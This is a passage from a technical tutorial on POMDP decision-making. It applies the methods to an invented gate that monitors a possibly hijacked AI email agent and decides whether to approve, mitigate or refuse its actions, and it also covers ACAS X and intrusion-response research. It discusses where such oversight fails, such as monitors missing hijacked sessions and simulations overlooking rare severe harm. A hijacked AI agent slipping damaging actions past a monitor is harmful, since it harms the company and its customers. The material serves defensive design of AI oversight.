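One fixed two-step plan for the gate is "mitigate now, then refuse if there is a flag and approve if there isn't". Its expected total is 13.81 in a benign session and −25.32 in a harmful one. If the session is harmful with probability p, the expected total is the weighted average of the two, 13.81 − 39.13p, which is a straight line in p. Researchers call the pair (13.81, −25.32) an alpha vector. With more than two hidden states, the vector has one number per state and the line becomes a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions.

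At each p, V₂ equals the highest of all such lines. It is therefore made of straight pieces and can only bend upwards, so it is convex.

Convexity also explains why free information never hurts. A reading moves p up or down but, on average, leaves it unchanged. On a convex curve, the average height of two points is at least the height of the curve at their average. In the example above, a reading moves p from 0.0592 to either 0.335 or 0.014, and the expected V₁ after the reading is 7.10, compared with 4.46 at 0.0592. V₁ is highest when p is near 0 or 1 and lowest somewhere in between.

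### Building and pruning the lines

Exact value iteration stores the lines instead of the values. Each round has two stages.

1. Build every candidate plan by choosing a first action and, for each possible reading, one of the lines from the previous round to follow afterwards.
2. Discard every candidate that is not the best at any belief.

In the gate example, the first round has three lines, one per action. The second round has 3 possible first actions and 3 possible next actions after each of 2 readings, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 candidate lines. Only five of these remain after pruning.

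| First action | After a flag | After a quiet reading | Expected total | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Mitigate | Approve | 18.25 − 152.45p | Below 0.028 |
| Approve | Refuse | Approve | 17.81 − 136.81p | 0.028 to 0.040 |
| Mitigate | Mitigate | Approve | 14.25 − 46.79p | 0.040 to 0.058 |
| Mitigate | Refuse | Approve | 13.81 − 39.13p | 0.058 to 0.184 |
| Refuse | Mitigate | Approve | 6.25 + 2p | Above 0.184 |

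The table is a complete two-step policy. Each action covers one unbroken range of p, which need not happen in other models.

Discarding a line is safe because any longer plan that used it could do at least as well with one of the remaining lines. Pruning is also necessary because a round that begins with n lines produces 3n² candidates at this gate. Without pruning, the first four rounds would produce 3, 27, 2,187 and more than 14 million candidates. With pruning, the third round produces only 75.

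The number of candidates grows much faster when readings are more detailed, because the number of possible readings is the exponent. If the monitor reported a score from one to ten instead of a flag, the second round would have 3 × 3¹⁰ = 177,147 candidates.

With two hidden states, comparing crossing points is enough to find the useless lines. With more states, the standard test solves a linear program for each candidate to check whether it beats all the others at some belief. Kaelbling and colleagues' method, the witness algorithm, avoids building the full list. It keeps a small set of plans for each first action and searches for a belief, called the witness, at which changing what one plan does after one reading would beat every plan in the set. It then adds the best plan for that belief, and stops when no witness exists.

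This saves a great deal of work only when few plans are useful. Kaelbling and colleagues found in 1998 that even the witness algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Computers have become much faster since, but the extra speed helps little with this kind of growth. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, likewise judged exact methods usable only on very simple problems.

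### What the complexity results mean for a small gate

Theory suggests that no algorithm will remove the difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that finding the best policy over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete, and the lecture notes *POMDP* summarise this result for horizons whose length is polynomial in the size of the problem. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, and the complete problems are the hardest in it. Most computer scientists believe that these problems need exponential time, but nobody has proved it.

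The problem is harder when the horizon is unlimited. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* credits Madani and colleagues with a 1999 proof that, under all the main ways of adding up rewards, it is undecidable whether a good enough policy exists. This means no program can correctly determine, for every POMDP and target reward, whether some policy beats the target.

Neither result prevents us from computing a policy for the invented gate. The first describes how the computation grows in the worst case as the problem gets larger, and the gate is tiny, with two states, three actions and two readings. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a geometric method handles each round of a two-state problem quickly.

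The second result concerns exact answers. When a true value equals the target or is extremely close to it, any finite calculation may fail to determine whether the value meets the target. A company doesn't need to settle such cases. With a discount factor of 0.95, events after the first 200 steps can change the gate's values by at most 0.01, so a finite calculation is good enough. A simple program could divide the range of p into 10,000 intervals and apply the Bellman equation 200 times at each dividing point. This takes about 12 million next-belief evaluations, which a laptop can do in seconds.

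The worst case matters once the modeller adds detail. The water plant model has 7,500 states, far too many for exact methods, and CAGE-2 has 10³⁹. A modeller who splits "harmful" into stages of attack, kinds of attacker and lasting faults in the agent will soon need an approximation.

### QMDP

The cheapest approximation, known as QMDP, treats the uncertainty as if it would vanish after the current decision. It has two steps.

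1. Pretend that the gate can see the hidden state, solve the resulting MDP, and record the value of each action in each state.
2. At each decision, average those values using the current belief and take the action with the highest average.

The first step is an ordinary MDP calculation, which computers can do for millions of states. For the invented gate, this calculation gives the following values.

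| | Benign | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 196.2 | 76.9 |
| Mitigate | 192.2 | 161.6 |
| Refuse | 184.2 | 186.2 |

Averaging these, weighted by the belief, gives thresholds of 0.045 and 0.246. The best policy's thresholds are about 0.04 and 0.18, and the one-step rule's are 0.048 and 0.286, so QMDP corrects less than half of the one-step rule's error. QMDP underestimates the danger of continuing while uncertain because it assumes that the gate will later recognise a hijacked session at once and restart it, making the outcome only 10 worse than for a benign session. The real gate may need several readings to detect the hijacking, and approves damaging emails in the meantime.

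QMDP also never gives up reward to gain information, because it assumes that the state will be fully known after the next action. This doesn't show in the original tiger problem, where listening has the smallest penalty of any way to avoid a blind guess. But if we add a fourth action, standing still, which has a penalty of 0.5 and reveals nothing, QMDP prefers it to listening when the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, because its penalty is 0.5 smaller. Standing still doesn't change the belief, so QMDP makes the same choice at every later step.

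A gate would have this problem if it had to use resources to get evidence, for instance by asking a person to investigate. QMDP would request the investigation only if it was worthwhile for another reason, such as delaying a possible attacker.

### Point-based methods

Point-based methods keep the alpha vectors but give up on covering every belief.

1. Choose a limited set of beliefs, usually by simulating sessions and recording the beliefs that occur.
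2. For each of these beliefs, work out which existing line is best after each action and reading, combine them into a new line for each first action, and keep only the best one.
3. Repeat until the values at the chosen beliefs stop changing, perhaps adding new beliefs along the way.

The number of lines can never exceed the number of chosen beliefs, so it can't explode. Each line still represents a real plan, so the stored values never overstate what the gate can achieve.

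Three beliefs, 0.005, 0.14 and 0.60, are nearly enough for two steps of the invented example. With them, the method keeps three of the five lines in the earlier table. It underestimates V₂ by at most 0.17, with the largest error near p = 0.039, and its two thresholds are correct to within 0.001.

The quality of the result depends on which beliefs the method includes. Suppose the simulations were mostly of quiet sessions and the method kept only the beliefs 0.005 and 0.14. It would then have no line that begins with a refusal, so at p = 0.60 it would mitigate, and mitigate again after a flag. That plan is worth −13.82, whereas refusing is worth 7.45. Simulations rarely reach high beliefs because harm is rare, so the modeller should add some high beliefs by hand.

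### Monte Carlo tree search

The methods described so far compute a policy before the gate goes into service. Monte Carlo tree search computes each decision as it comes up, by simulating many possible futures from the current belief. The best-known version for POMDPs is POMCP, which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010.

1. Draw one particle from the current belief and treat it as the truth.
2. Simulate forwards through a tree of actions and readings. At each point, choose the action with the highest average reward so far, plus a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried there.
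3. On reaching a part of the tree that is new, add it, and finish the simulation with some quick default rule.
4. Add the simulated total to the averages of all the actions along the path.
5. After thousands of repetitions, take the action with the best average. Once the real reading arrives, keep the matching branch of the tree and its particles as the new belief.

POMCP needs only a simulator that can generate a next state, a reading and a reward, not tables of probabilities, and it considers only beliefs that can follow from the current one. It can therefore handle problems with far too many states for an alpha vector. Unlike QMDP, it can also identify when a reading is worth having even if taking it lowers the immediate reward, because the simulated gate's actions have to be based on its simulated readings.

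Planning by simulation can miss rare, severe harm. Suppose the example's loss of 100 is an average, with one email in five causing a loss of 500 and the rest causing none. At p = 0.14, a simulated approval then has only a 2.8% chance of including the damaging email, and there is a 6% chance that 100 simulated approvals all miss it. In that case, approving would probably look like the best action, although its true expected reward at this belief is −5.4. Running more simulations reduces the risk, but the agent has to wait longer for the gate's decision. Some designers also add a shield, a separate check that removes forbidden actions before the search begins.

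### ACAS X

The most thoroughly tested system of this kind protects aircraft from collisions. Large airliners carry a device that detects nearby traffic and, in the last minute before a possible collision, advises the pilots how to avoid it. The established device is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor, ACAS X, computes its advice by dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration. *Reward Function Optimization of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Collision Avoidance System* (2022) describes the POMDP model of the problem as the core of the whole ACAS X family.

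Both systems use interventions of different strengths. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that a traffic alert only draws the pilots' attention to another aircraft, while a resolution advisory recommends a manoeuvre. The mildest advisories tell the pilots not to climb or not to descend, which may require no change at all. Stronger ones tell them to level off or to climb at a stated rate. These interventions correspond only loosely to approve, mitigate and refuse, but the trade-off is the same. People may die if a warning comes too late, while too many needless warnings disrupt safe flights and lead pilots to distrust the system.

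TCAS makes this trade-off with many hand-written rules. It extends each aircraft's path in a straight line and compares the time and distance of closest approach with fixed limits. Katz and colleagues report that even small changes to these rules can have far-reaching effects on safety and the number of alerts, so each change needs extensive analysis.

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how ACAS X replaces the rules with a computed table. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision, a small penalty to each advisory, and further penalties to reversing or strengthening one. A program then works backwards from a possible collision to find the action with the lowest total penalty for each combination of positions and speeds. There may be 10 million such combinations, but the calculation took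 about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

This calculation treats the positions and speeds as known. During flight, the system accounts for uncertainty by turning its sensor readings into a probability distribution over the states once a second and using that distribution to look up the best action. Katz and colleagues describe the distribution as a set of weighted samples. Kochenderfer and colleagues don't use the name QMDP, but their method likewise solves an MDP in advance and then applies a belief to its values.

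QMDP ignores the benefit of gathering information, but this probably does little harm here because new sensor readings arrive whatever the system advises. The table can still favour waiting, because an MDP can represent uncertainty about the future. QMDP leaves out only the benefit of learning more about the current state. In a simplified version of the model, when the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to delay the alert briefly and see which ends up higher, because an early alert might prove unnecessary or advise the wrong direction.

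In the same simplified model, the system issues no alert when a collision is less than five seconds away, because the model assumes that pilots take five seconds to respond. The version for real aircraft assumes a range of response times, some shorter than five seconds.

In simulated encounters, Kochenderfer and colleagues found that ACAS X reduced the risk of collision by 47% compared with TCAS and issued 40% fewer alerts. Moving a single alert threshold could not have achieved both. Alerts fell most in routine situations, by 56% when aircraft were deliberately flying 500 feet apart in altitude and by 78% when they were 1,000 feet apart. These results followed six rounds in which experts reviewed the system's behaviour and asked for changes, so they did not come from the designers' initial choice of costs alone.

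Regulators have since accepted the system, though slowly. RTCA, an American aviation standards body, approved it in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows large turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in place of the older system. The figures above come from simulations made years before either decision and do not directly measure the system's performance in service.

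The 2012 tests also showed one clear failure, in which ACAS X issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached closely spaced parallel runways. Such aircraft fly close together on purpose and rarely pose a danger, but the designers had left parallel approaches out of the model they used to compute the table, so the optimisation could not account for them.

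## When the best policy is a set of thresholds

The best policy for the invented gate uses two thresholds on p. The gate approves when p is below about 0.04, refuses when p is above about 0.18, and mitigates in between. Anyone can understand this rule without knowing how value iteration works. A manager who finds the gate too strict can raise a threshold and know exactly which decisions will change. An auditor can check each logged decision against the p recorded beside it, but also has to check how p was calculated, because good thresholds don't help if the belief is wrong.

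Thresholds also make the best policy easier to find. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, points out that if there are two actions and the policy never becomes less strict as the belief rises, the policy must be a step function, so finding it means finding one number. *A Note on Quality Control under Markovian Deterioration* similarly replaces backward induction with a search over a single number for a two-state inspection problem.

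In some POMDPs, the best action changes and then changes back as p rises, so a search limited to simple thresholds would miss the best policy.

### Why a final stop covers one interval

In the example, refusing ends the session and starts a new one. The value of refusing at belief p is therefore

L(p) = −2 + 2p + 0.95 × 163

where 163 is the value of a new session before its first reading. The new session's prospects don't depend on p, so L is a straight line, rising from about 153 at p = 0 to about 155 at p = 1. The value function V is convex, and it never lies below L because the gate can always refuse.

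Suppose refusing is best at two beliefs, p₁ and p₂, so that V equals L at both. Because V is convex, it lies on or below the straight line joining these two points for every belief between them, and that line is L. V is also never below L, so the two are equal from p₁ to p₂, and refusing is best at every belief in between. The beliefs at which refusing is best therefore form a single interval.

This interval gives a single threshold only if it extends to p = 1. If the session is certainly harmful, refusing is worth about 155. Mitigating loses 20 immediately, and no belief is worth more than about 165, so mitigating is worth at most −20 + 0.95 × 165, or about 137. Approving is worth even less. Refusing is therefore best from the threshold up to p = 1.

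The interval argument holds for any monitor and any rewards for the other actions, but only if a refusal ends the session. Otherwise, the value of refusing depends on the gate's later actions, so it is a curve rather than a line. The values of approving and mitigating are curves for the same reason. These two curves still cross only once in the example, because each 0.01 increase in p lowers the immediate reward for approving by 0.84 relative to mitigating, and the effects on later steps can offset at most a little over half of that.

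### Conditions for more than two hidden states

With three or more hidden states, the belief is a list of probabilities, so it is no longer obvious when one belief is higher than another. Suppose the states are benign, preparing an attack and attacking, and compare the beliefs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The second looks worse because it assigns a higher probability to an attack. But if the next reading rules out a current attack, the probability of preparation becomes 0.22 under the first belief and 0.125 under the second, so the second is now safer.

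The likelihood-ratio order avoids such reversals. Number the states from safest to worst. Belief b′ is at least as high as belief b if, for every pair of states i < j,

b′(j) b(i) ≥ b′(i) b(j)

In words, the ratio of b′ to b must never fall as the states get worse. Bayes' rule multiplies both beliefs by the same likelihoods, so a reading can't reverse this order. But many pairs of beliefs, including the two above, have no order.

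The belief must also respond sensibly to alarming readings and to the passage of time. The usual condition for this is that the observation and transition matrices are totally positive of order 2 (TP2). A matrix M is TP2 if, for all rows i < j and columns k < l,

M(i, k) M(j, l) ≥ M(i, l) M(j, k)

For observations, this means a more alarming reading is always stronger evidence for the worse state. For transitions, it means a worse current state makes worse states relatively more likely at the next step.

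Lovejoy showed in 1987 that when both kinds of matrix are TP2 and every action's reward falls as the state gets worse, the value function falls as the belief rises in the likelihood-ratio order. To determine the order of the actions, the advantage of each stricter action over the next milder one must also grow with the belief. Krishnamurthy works with costs instead of rewards and calls the equivalent property submodularity. If the extra cost of the next stricter action falls as the belief rises, the best action never becomes milder.

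| Condition | Check for the invented gate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every action earns less in a worse state | Approve 10 and −100, mitigate 6 and −20, refuse −2 and 0 | Fails for refuse |
| Transitions are TP2 | Difference between the two products: 0.98 for approve, 0.48 for mitigate, 0 for refuse | Holds |
| Observations are TP2 | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.70 | Holds |
| Stricter actions gain in a worse state | Mitigate over approve −4 and 80, refuse over mitigate −8 and 20 | Holds for immediate rewards |

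The gate fails the first condition but still has simple thresholds, which is possible because these conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The failure causes V to rise slightly with p in the range where the gate refuses.

The last row is incomplete because the condition applies to total rewards, and the table covers only immediate ones. When actions change the hidden state, checking the later rewards is usually the hard part. Lovejoy's proof that the best policy is monotone covers only a simple machine-replacement problem. For other problems, Lovejoy gave a lower bound on how strict the best policy must be. For general POMDPs, Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which specially constructed one-step rules bound the best policy from above and below. Where the two bounds agree, they determine the gate's best action without requiring a solution to the POMDP.

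With two hidden states, the modeller can easily meet the condition on observations by sorting the readings in order of likelihood ratio. If a monitor's score of 9 is more incriminating than its score of 10, the modeller can swap the two. With three states, there may be no ordering that satisfies the condition. This happens, for example, if login attempts are common while an attacker prepares but rare before and afterwards.

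The condition on transitions can fail too. Suppose the states are benign, mistaken and hijacked, and a reminder of the task usually brings a hijacked agent back to benign but rarely corrects a mistaken one. Mitigating in the worst state then tends to lead to a better next state than mitigating in the middle one. If a modeller splits "harmful" into mistaken and hijacked like this, these theorems no longer guarantee an orderly policy.

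### When the same action returns

In *Quality Control Under Markovian Deterioration*, Ross (1968) showed that the best policy can be disorderly even with two hidden states. He analysed the machine mentioned earlier, whose condition stays hidden unless the operator inspects. The machine turns bad with some probability in each period and stays bad until the operator repairs it. The operator can produce an item without inspecting it, produce one and inspect it, or repair the machine. Girshick and Rubin had earlier claimed that three regions were enough for a closely related problem, and Ross credits Taylor with the first counterexample.

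In Ross's example, the machine turns bad with probability 0.1 per period. An item from a bad machine costs 4, inspection costs 6 and repair costs 10. With eight periods left and no discounting, the best policy has four regions.

| Probability that the machine is bad | Best action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.404 | Produce |
| 0.404 to 0.489 | Produce and inspect |
| 0.489 to 0.521 | Produce |
| Above 0.521 | Repair |

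The operator produces in two regions, for different reasons. In the lower region, the machine is probably good, so the operator wants to keep it running. In the upper region, the operator will repair the machine next period whatever happens, and makes one last item first. Inspection is worthwhile only between these regions, where the result could change the decision.

The intervals for inspection and repair can't split in this way. Both actions leave the operator certain of the machine's condition, so their values are straight lines and the earlier argument applies. Producing leaves the operator unsure of the condition, so its value is a curve, and producing can be best in two separate intervals. Ross proved that this model always has an optimal policy with at most four regions.

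In his example, a simpler rule would have cost only slightly more. At a probability of 0.5, the expected total costs are 19.13 for producing, 19.18 for inspecting and 19.22 for repairing, and inspection never saves more than about 0.2.

Later work extended the result to machines with more than two conditions. *Markovian Deterioration with Uncertain Information* (1976) proves that four regions are still enough if the machine never improves by itself and its transition matrix is TP2. Mine and Kawai (1982) credit Rosenfield with showing that an orderly four-region policy is optimal for an inspection and replacement problem. *A Markov Quality Control Process Subject to Partial Observation* gives conditions on the quality of imperfect readings under which a two-state problem has a particularly simple policy.

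The same thing could happen at a gate where mitigation means running an action in a sandbox, which reveals whether the agent is hijacked, while approving an action produces no reading. As the probability that the agent is hijacked rises, the gate might approve, then use the sandbox, then approve again, and finally refuse. An auditor would probably mistake the second range of approvals for a programming error.

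Such a range is plausible only if one more approval loses less than stopping now, as one more bad item does in Ross's example. This could be true of a long database migration, if abandoning it would lose a lot and each step does little damage. It is not true in the invented example, where approving in a harmful session loses 100 and refusing an honest agent loses only 2. The example's monitor also reads every proposal whatever the gate does, so the gate never has to choose a milder or stricter action just to get a reading.

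### Nested thresholds in a network

Most gates have several interventions of increasing severity, and Hammar and Stadler proved a threshold result for a defender in that position. Their 2022 study concerns an organisation whose servers sit behind a public gateway, which both clients and attackers can use. The defender has up to three measures and must take them in a fixed order:

1. Revoke all user certificates, which recovers any accounts the attacker has taken over.
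2. Block traffic from addresses that the intrusion detection system has flagged.
3. Block all traffic through the gateway, which stops the attacker and the service alike.

The hidden state is whether an intrusion is under way. An intrusion begins with probability 0.01 at each half-minute step, so on average it starts after 50 minutes. At each step the defender sees the number of severe alerts, warnings and login attempts, and decides only whether to take the next measure now or wait. The defender earns 1 for each step in which the service runs and loses up to 10 for each step of an intrusion. Taking a measure interrupts the service but brings a reward if an intrusion is under way.

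Hammar and Stadler call each measure a stop. If l stops remain, the defender should take the next one when the probability of an intrusion reaches a threshold αₗ, and the thresholds satisfy

α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ α_L

where L is the number of stops needed to defeat the attacker. The defender therefore revokes certificates at the lowest belief and closes the gateway only at the highest. The intrusion ends only after the last stop, and each stop takes one step, so a defender with more stops still to take has to begin sooner.

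The proof starts with the last stop, where the interval argument applies. The interval extends to certainty of an intrusion because waiting during a known intrusion only adds losses. For earlier stops, Hammar and Stadler use induction over the rounds of value iteration to show that the stopping regions are nested, so if it is best to stop with l − 1 stops left, it is also best to stop with l left. Finally, they use the TP2 conditions to show that each region is unbroken.

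They suggest that the condition on observations holds if alert counts are stochastically higher during an intrusion. That isn't quite enough, because the condition requires TP2, which is a stronger property. This doesn't matter here because there are only two hidden states before the episode ends, so sorting the possible observations by likelihood ratio satisfies the condition.

A more serious limitation for a gate is that the earlier stops in the model don't affect the intrusion, which is certain to continue until the last stop. In the invented example, mitigation returns a hijacked agent to its task half the time, and the gate can approve the next email as usual. The theorem doesn't cover an intervention like this, which may work by itself and which the gate can later relax.

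### Learning the thresholds from an emulated network

The alert probabilities came from the copied company network mentioned earlier. Hammar and Stadler built it from software containers, with 31 components, simulated clients and real attack tools, and ran three scripted attackers against it. The novice scans the network noisily and guesses passwords, and takes one stop to defeat. The experienced attacker scans more quietly, combines password guessing with software exploits, and takes two stops to defeat. The expert doesn't guess passwords and takes all three stops to defeat.

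Alert counts under the novice attacker differed clearly from normal traffic, but counts under the two stronger attackers mostly overlapped with it. The defender could therefore learn little about the stronger attackers from a single step and had to accumulate evidence.

To learn the thresholds, Hammar and Stadler devised an algorithm called T-SPSA, which works as follows.

1. Start with random thresholds.
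2. For each threshold, toss a coin to choose a direction. Create one version of the policy by moving every threshold slightly in its chosen direction, and another by moving every threshold the opposite way.
3. Simulate one episode with each version.
4. Use the difference in total reward to estimate which way to move the thresholds, and move them a little.
5. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

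Each update takes only two simulated episodes, regardless of the number of thresholds. The policy is slightly random during learning, so that small changes in a threshold have gradual effects. The defender stops with probability 50% at the threshold and 87% when the odds of an intrusion are 10% higher. The algorithm may settle on thresholds that are only locally optimal, so Hammar and Stadler ran it from several starting points.

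They trained a separate policy against each attacker for 10,000 episodes, which took about four hours, and repeated this with five random seeds. They evaluated the policies in 500 simulated episodes and in five episodes on the copied network. The learned policies prevented nearly all intrusions and seldom stopped before one had begun, although early stops were more common against the two quieter attackers. Their rewards came close to those of an ideal defender that knows when the intrusion starts. The policies also did much better than both a rule that stops at any alert and the standard prevention mode of Snort, a widely used intrusion detection system.

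PPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm that trains a neural network, found policies about as good as T-SPSA's within an hour but learned more slowly. HSVI, a point-based method, did not converge in the time available. T-SPSA also outperformed Shiryaev's algorithm, a classical change-detection method that stops when the probability of a change passes one fixed threshold, here 0.75. Hammar and Stadler attribute this advantage to T-SPSA's use of several thresholds, but that can explain it only for the two stronger attackers. One stop defeats the novice, so both methods use a single threshold in that case.

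These results are good evidence that a defender can learn near-optimal thresholds from measured alert statistics, but weaker evidence about how the policies would perform on a real network. Each policy was tested against the attacker it had trained against, and its model already included the number of stops that attacker required. The copied network supplied both the training statistics and the final test, so the test could reveal errors in the simulation but not differences between the copy and a real company's network. Hammar and Stadler also acknowledge that the defender learns only when to act, not which measure to take, and that the attacker follows a fixed script and can't time its moves in response to the defender.

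### Switching curves

*Scalable Learning of Intrusion Response through Recursive Decomposition* (Hammar and Stadler, 2023) later relaxed both restrictions. It lets the defender move a server to another part of the network, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down, or revoke access to it. It also models the attacker as a player with its own strategy, but the threshold result concerns the defender's best response to any fixed attacker strategy.

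The size of this problem grows exponentially with the number of servers, so they divided it into one small problem per server. Each server has three attack states: the attacker hasn't found it, has found it, or has broken in. The belief about a server is a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. A switching curve divides the triangle into a region where the defender should act and a region where it should wait, which a single number can't do.

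The proof separates choosing a defensive measure from choosing when to take it. Once the measure is fixed, the timing is a stopping problem, because in this model every measure resets the server to the state in which the attacker hasn't found it. Hammar and Stadler then apply a theorem from Krishnamurthy's 2016 book on POMDPs. The theorem requires the alert probabilities to be TP2, which is restrictive with three states because sorting the readings may not be enough to meet that condition.

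The division into small problems also depends on strong assumptions. A server's alerts must depend only on its own state, and breaking into one server must not make it easier to break into the next. A company with many software agents could likewise give each session its own policy, provided that one hijacked agent can't pass instructions to another.

### Restarting without readings

Some systems give no readings between interventions, so the decision maker must decide when to intervene based on the time that has passed. Avrachenkov, Piunovskiy and Zhang (2026), in *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs*, study a controller that can either leave the system alone, in which case the state changes unseen, or restart it, which draws a new state from a fixed distribution and reveals it. The belief then depends only on the state observed at the last restart and the number of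 steps since.

They proved that the best policy is to restart after a certain number of steps. The main assumption is that the system deteriorates on average. If F(x) is the cost per step in state x, the expected cost one step later must be at least F(x) for every x. A system that can only get worse satisfies this. The cost of waiting then rises with time while the cost of restarting stays the same, so the two can cross only once. There can be infinitely many states, and the state can be a continuous quantity such as wear.

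The optimal waiting time may depend on the last observed state. Suppose the states can be ordered from better to worse, worse states have higher costs, and a worse state now leads to worse states later. Then the optimal wait from a worse state is never longer than from a better one.

These results cover discounted and undiscounted total costs. For the long-run average cost, Avrachenkov and colleagues also assume that the expected cost approaches the same long-run level at a geometric rate from every starting state, and that the savings from a fresh start eventually exceed the extra cost of restarting. Without the second assumption, never restarting might be best.

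The theorem does not quite apply to the invented gate, even with the monitor switched off. In Avrachenkov and colleagues' model, the system still incurs the current state's cost during the step in which it restarts, whereas refusing a harmful email prevents its damage. With two hidden states, the interval argument still shows that refusing is best when the belief p is above some threshold. Without readings, p rises steadily while the gate approves, so the gate should refuse after a fixed number of emails. If it could only approve or refuse, its best policy would be to repeatedly approve two emails, refuse the third and start a new session. This schedule earns a total reward of about 80, roughly half of what the gate earns with its monitor and the option to mitigate.

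## Putting hard limits on harm

The best policy for the invented gate lets some harm through by design. Suppose again that one email in five from a hijacked agent loses 500 and the rest lose nothing, so the average loss is 100. The gate approves the first email whenever the monitor is quiet. Of every 10,000 sessions, about 200 are harmful by the first email. The monitor misses 40 of those, and eight of the 40 emails do damage. Those eight emails lose 4,000 in total, while the approved first emails in benign sessions earn about 88,000.

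That may be a sensible trade-off when each damaging email costs 500, but the calculation uses only the average loss. If damaging emails were 100 times as costly and 100 times as rare, the average loss would still be 100 and the thresholds would not change. One session in 125,000 would then lose 50,000 on its first email, which might bankrupt the company.

A modeller can respond in four ways, and each gives a different guarantee.

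| Remedy | What the modeller sets | Guarantee, if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| Larger penalty | A price for harm | The best trade-off at that price, with no cap on harm |
| Constraint on expected harm | A budget | Average harm over many sessions stays within the budget |
| Limit on tail loss | A share of worst cases and a maximum loss | The average loss in those cases stays below the maximum |
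| Filter | A definition of failure | Every permitted action leaves some way to avoid failure |

### A price or a budget

Suppose the company adds a penalty of 100 for approving in a harmful session, lowering that reward from −100 to −200. The harm avoided by mitigating rises from 80 to 180, so the one-step threshold for approving falls from 4/84 (0.048) to 4/184 (0.022). The gate now mitigates at p = 0.035, where it used to approve.

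The first email is handled as before, because that decision changes only when the loss exceeds about 900, an added penalty of about 800. Above that, the gate would never approve anything, because p never gets low enough. Raising a penalty can therefore have no effect on a decision over a wide range and then suddenly reverse it. Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2023), in *Risk-aware shielding of Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning policies*, object that the relationship between a penalty and the resulting risk is never explicit and often impossible to evaluate.

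A constrained POMDP limits expected harm directly. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) defines it as a POMDP with an added nonnegative cost function C(s, a) and a limit ĉ. The best policy maximizes expected total reward while keeping expected total cost, counted from the starting belief, at or below ĉ. *Linear programming-based solution methods for constrained partially observable Markov decision processes* (2022) describes this approach as more rigorous than combining reward and cost into one number.

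The two remedies are closely linked. Let C be 1 for approving in a harmful session and 0 otherwise. Adding a penalty of λ means maximising the expected total of R − λC. Suppose the best policy for this penalised reward has an expected total of c for C. Another policy with the same or a lower expected total of C can't have a higher expected reward, because its penalised total would then be higher too. The first policy is therefore also the best one under a budget of c. The practical difference is whether the company sets λ and finds out how much harm results, or sets a limit on harm and finds out the corresponding λ.

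Converting a budget into a penalty is harder, because the best policy under a budget may have to choose actions at random. If the gate approves every unflagged first email, four sessions in 1,000 have a harmful approval, and if it approves none, no sessions do. Under a budget of two per 1,000, the best policy is to approve a random half of the unflagged emails and mitigate the rest. At a penalty of about 800, the two actions have equal expected value, so only the budget determines how often to take each. Customers may find it hard to accept that their attachments were removed at random.

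A budget also makes the best policy harder to compute. The Bellman equation assumes that the best continuation from a belief does not depend on how the gate reached that belief. Under a budget, however, the best continuation depends on how much harm the policy allows elsewhere. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) notes that working backwards may therefore fail even when the state is visible, although a linear program still finds the best policy in that case.

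*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) measures how much a limit on expected cost reduces the performance of an agent that moves around a grid with noisy observations. The limit was 0.692.

| Policy | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, no limit | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Hidden state, with the limit | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| Visible state, with the limit | 4.162 | 0.692 |

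The limit nearly halved the harm and reduced the reward by 12%. Under the same limit, the agent would have earned 21% more reward if it could have seen the state, so in this problem, better sensors would have helped it more than a looser limit.

### A limit on average and a limit at every belief

A harm budget counted from the start of a session limits the average harm over all the ways the session could go. A policy can therefore stay within the budget while risking serious harm in a few sessions, as long as it risks very little in most.

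Suppose the company removes harm from the reward because the budget now covers it. In a benign session, approving then earns 10 and mitigating earns 6. The budget allows ten harmful approvals of first emails per 1,000 sessions, and approving every unflagged email uses four of them. The best policy uses the other six by approving three in eight flagged emails at random. The gate then meets the 1% limit on average, even though each flagged email it approves has, by its own estimate, a 14% chance of coming from a harmful session.

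*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* calls such behaviour "stochastic self-destruction", and gives an example in which the best policy meets its limit on average but in half of all runs takes actions known to break it. The paper proposes limiting the expected future cost after every history. At the gate, a simple version would allow approval only when p is at most 0.01. This rule also satisfies the average limit, and it never approves a flagged first email.

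A limit of this kind can change what a policy needs to remember. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) studies processes with a visible state, where the expected discounted cost after every reachable history must stay within a bound set by the current state. It shows that a policy based on the current state alone can earn less reward than one that also uses the history. Finding even an approximately best policy of the simpler kind is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. But when policies can use the history, Gan and Mandal's algorithm finds a nearly optimal one in polynomial time, if the designer allows each bound to be exceeded by a small chosen amount. Their result doesn't cover hidden states.

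### Limiting the tail

A tail limit targets the rare, high-loss cases that an average obscures. The usual measure is conditional value at risk, the average loss in a chosen share of worst cases, such as the worst 1%.

One approval at p = 0.04, with an average loss of 100 if the session is harmful, has an expected loss of 4 in every row below, but the tail of the loss distribution differs between rows.

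| Loss if the session is harmful | Average loss in the worst 1% | Average loss in the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Always 100 | 100 | 100 |
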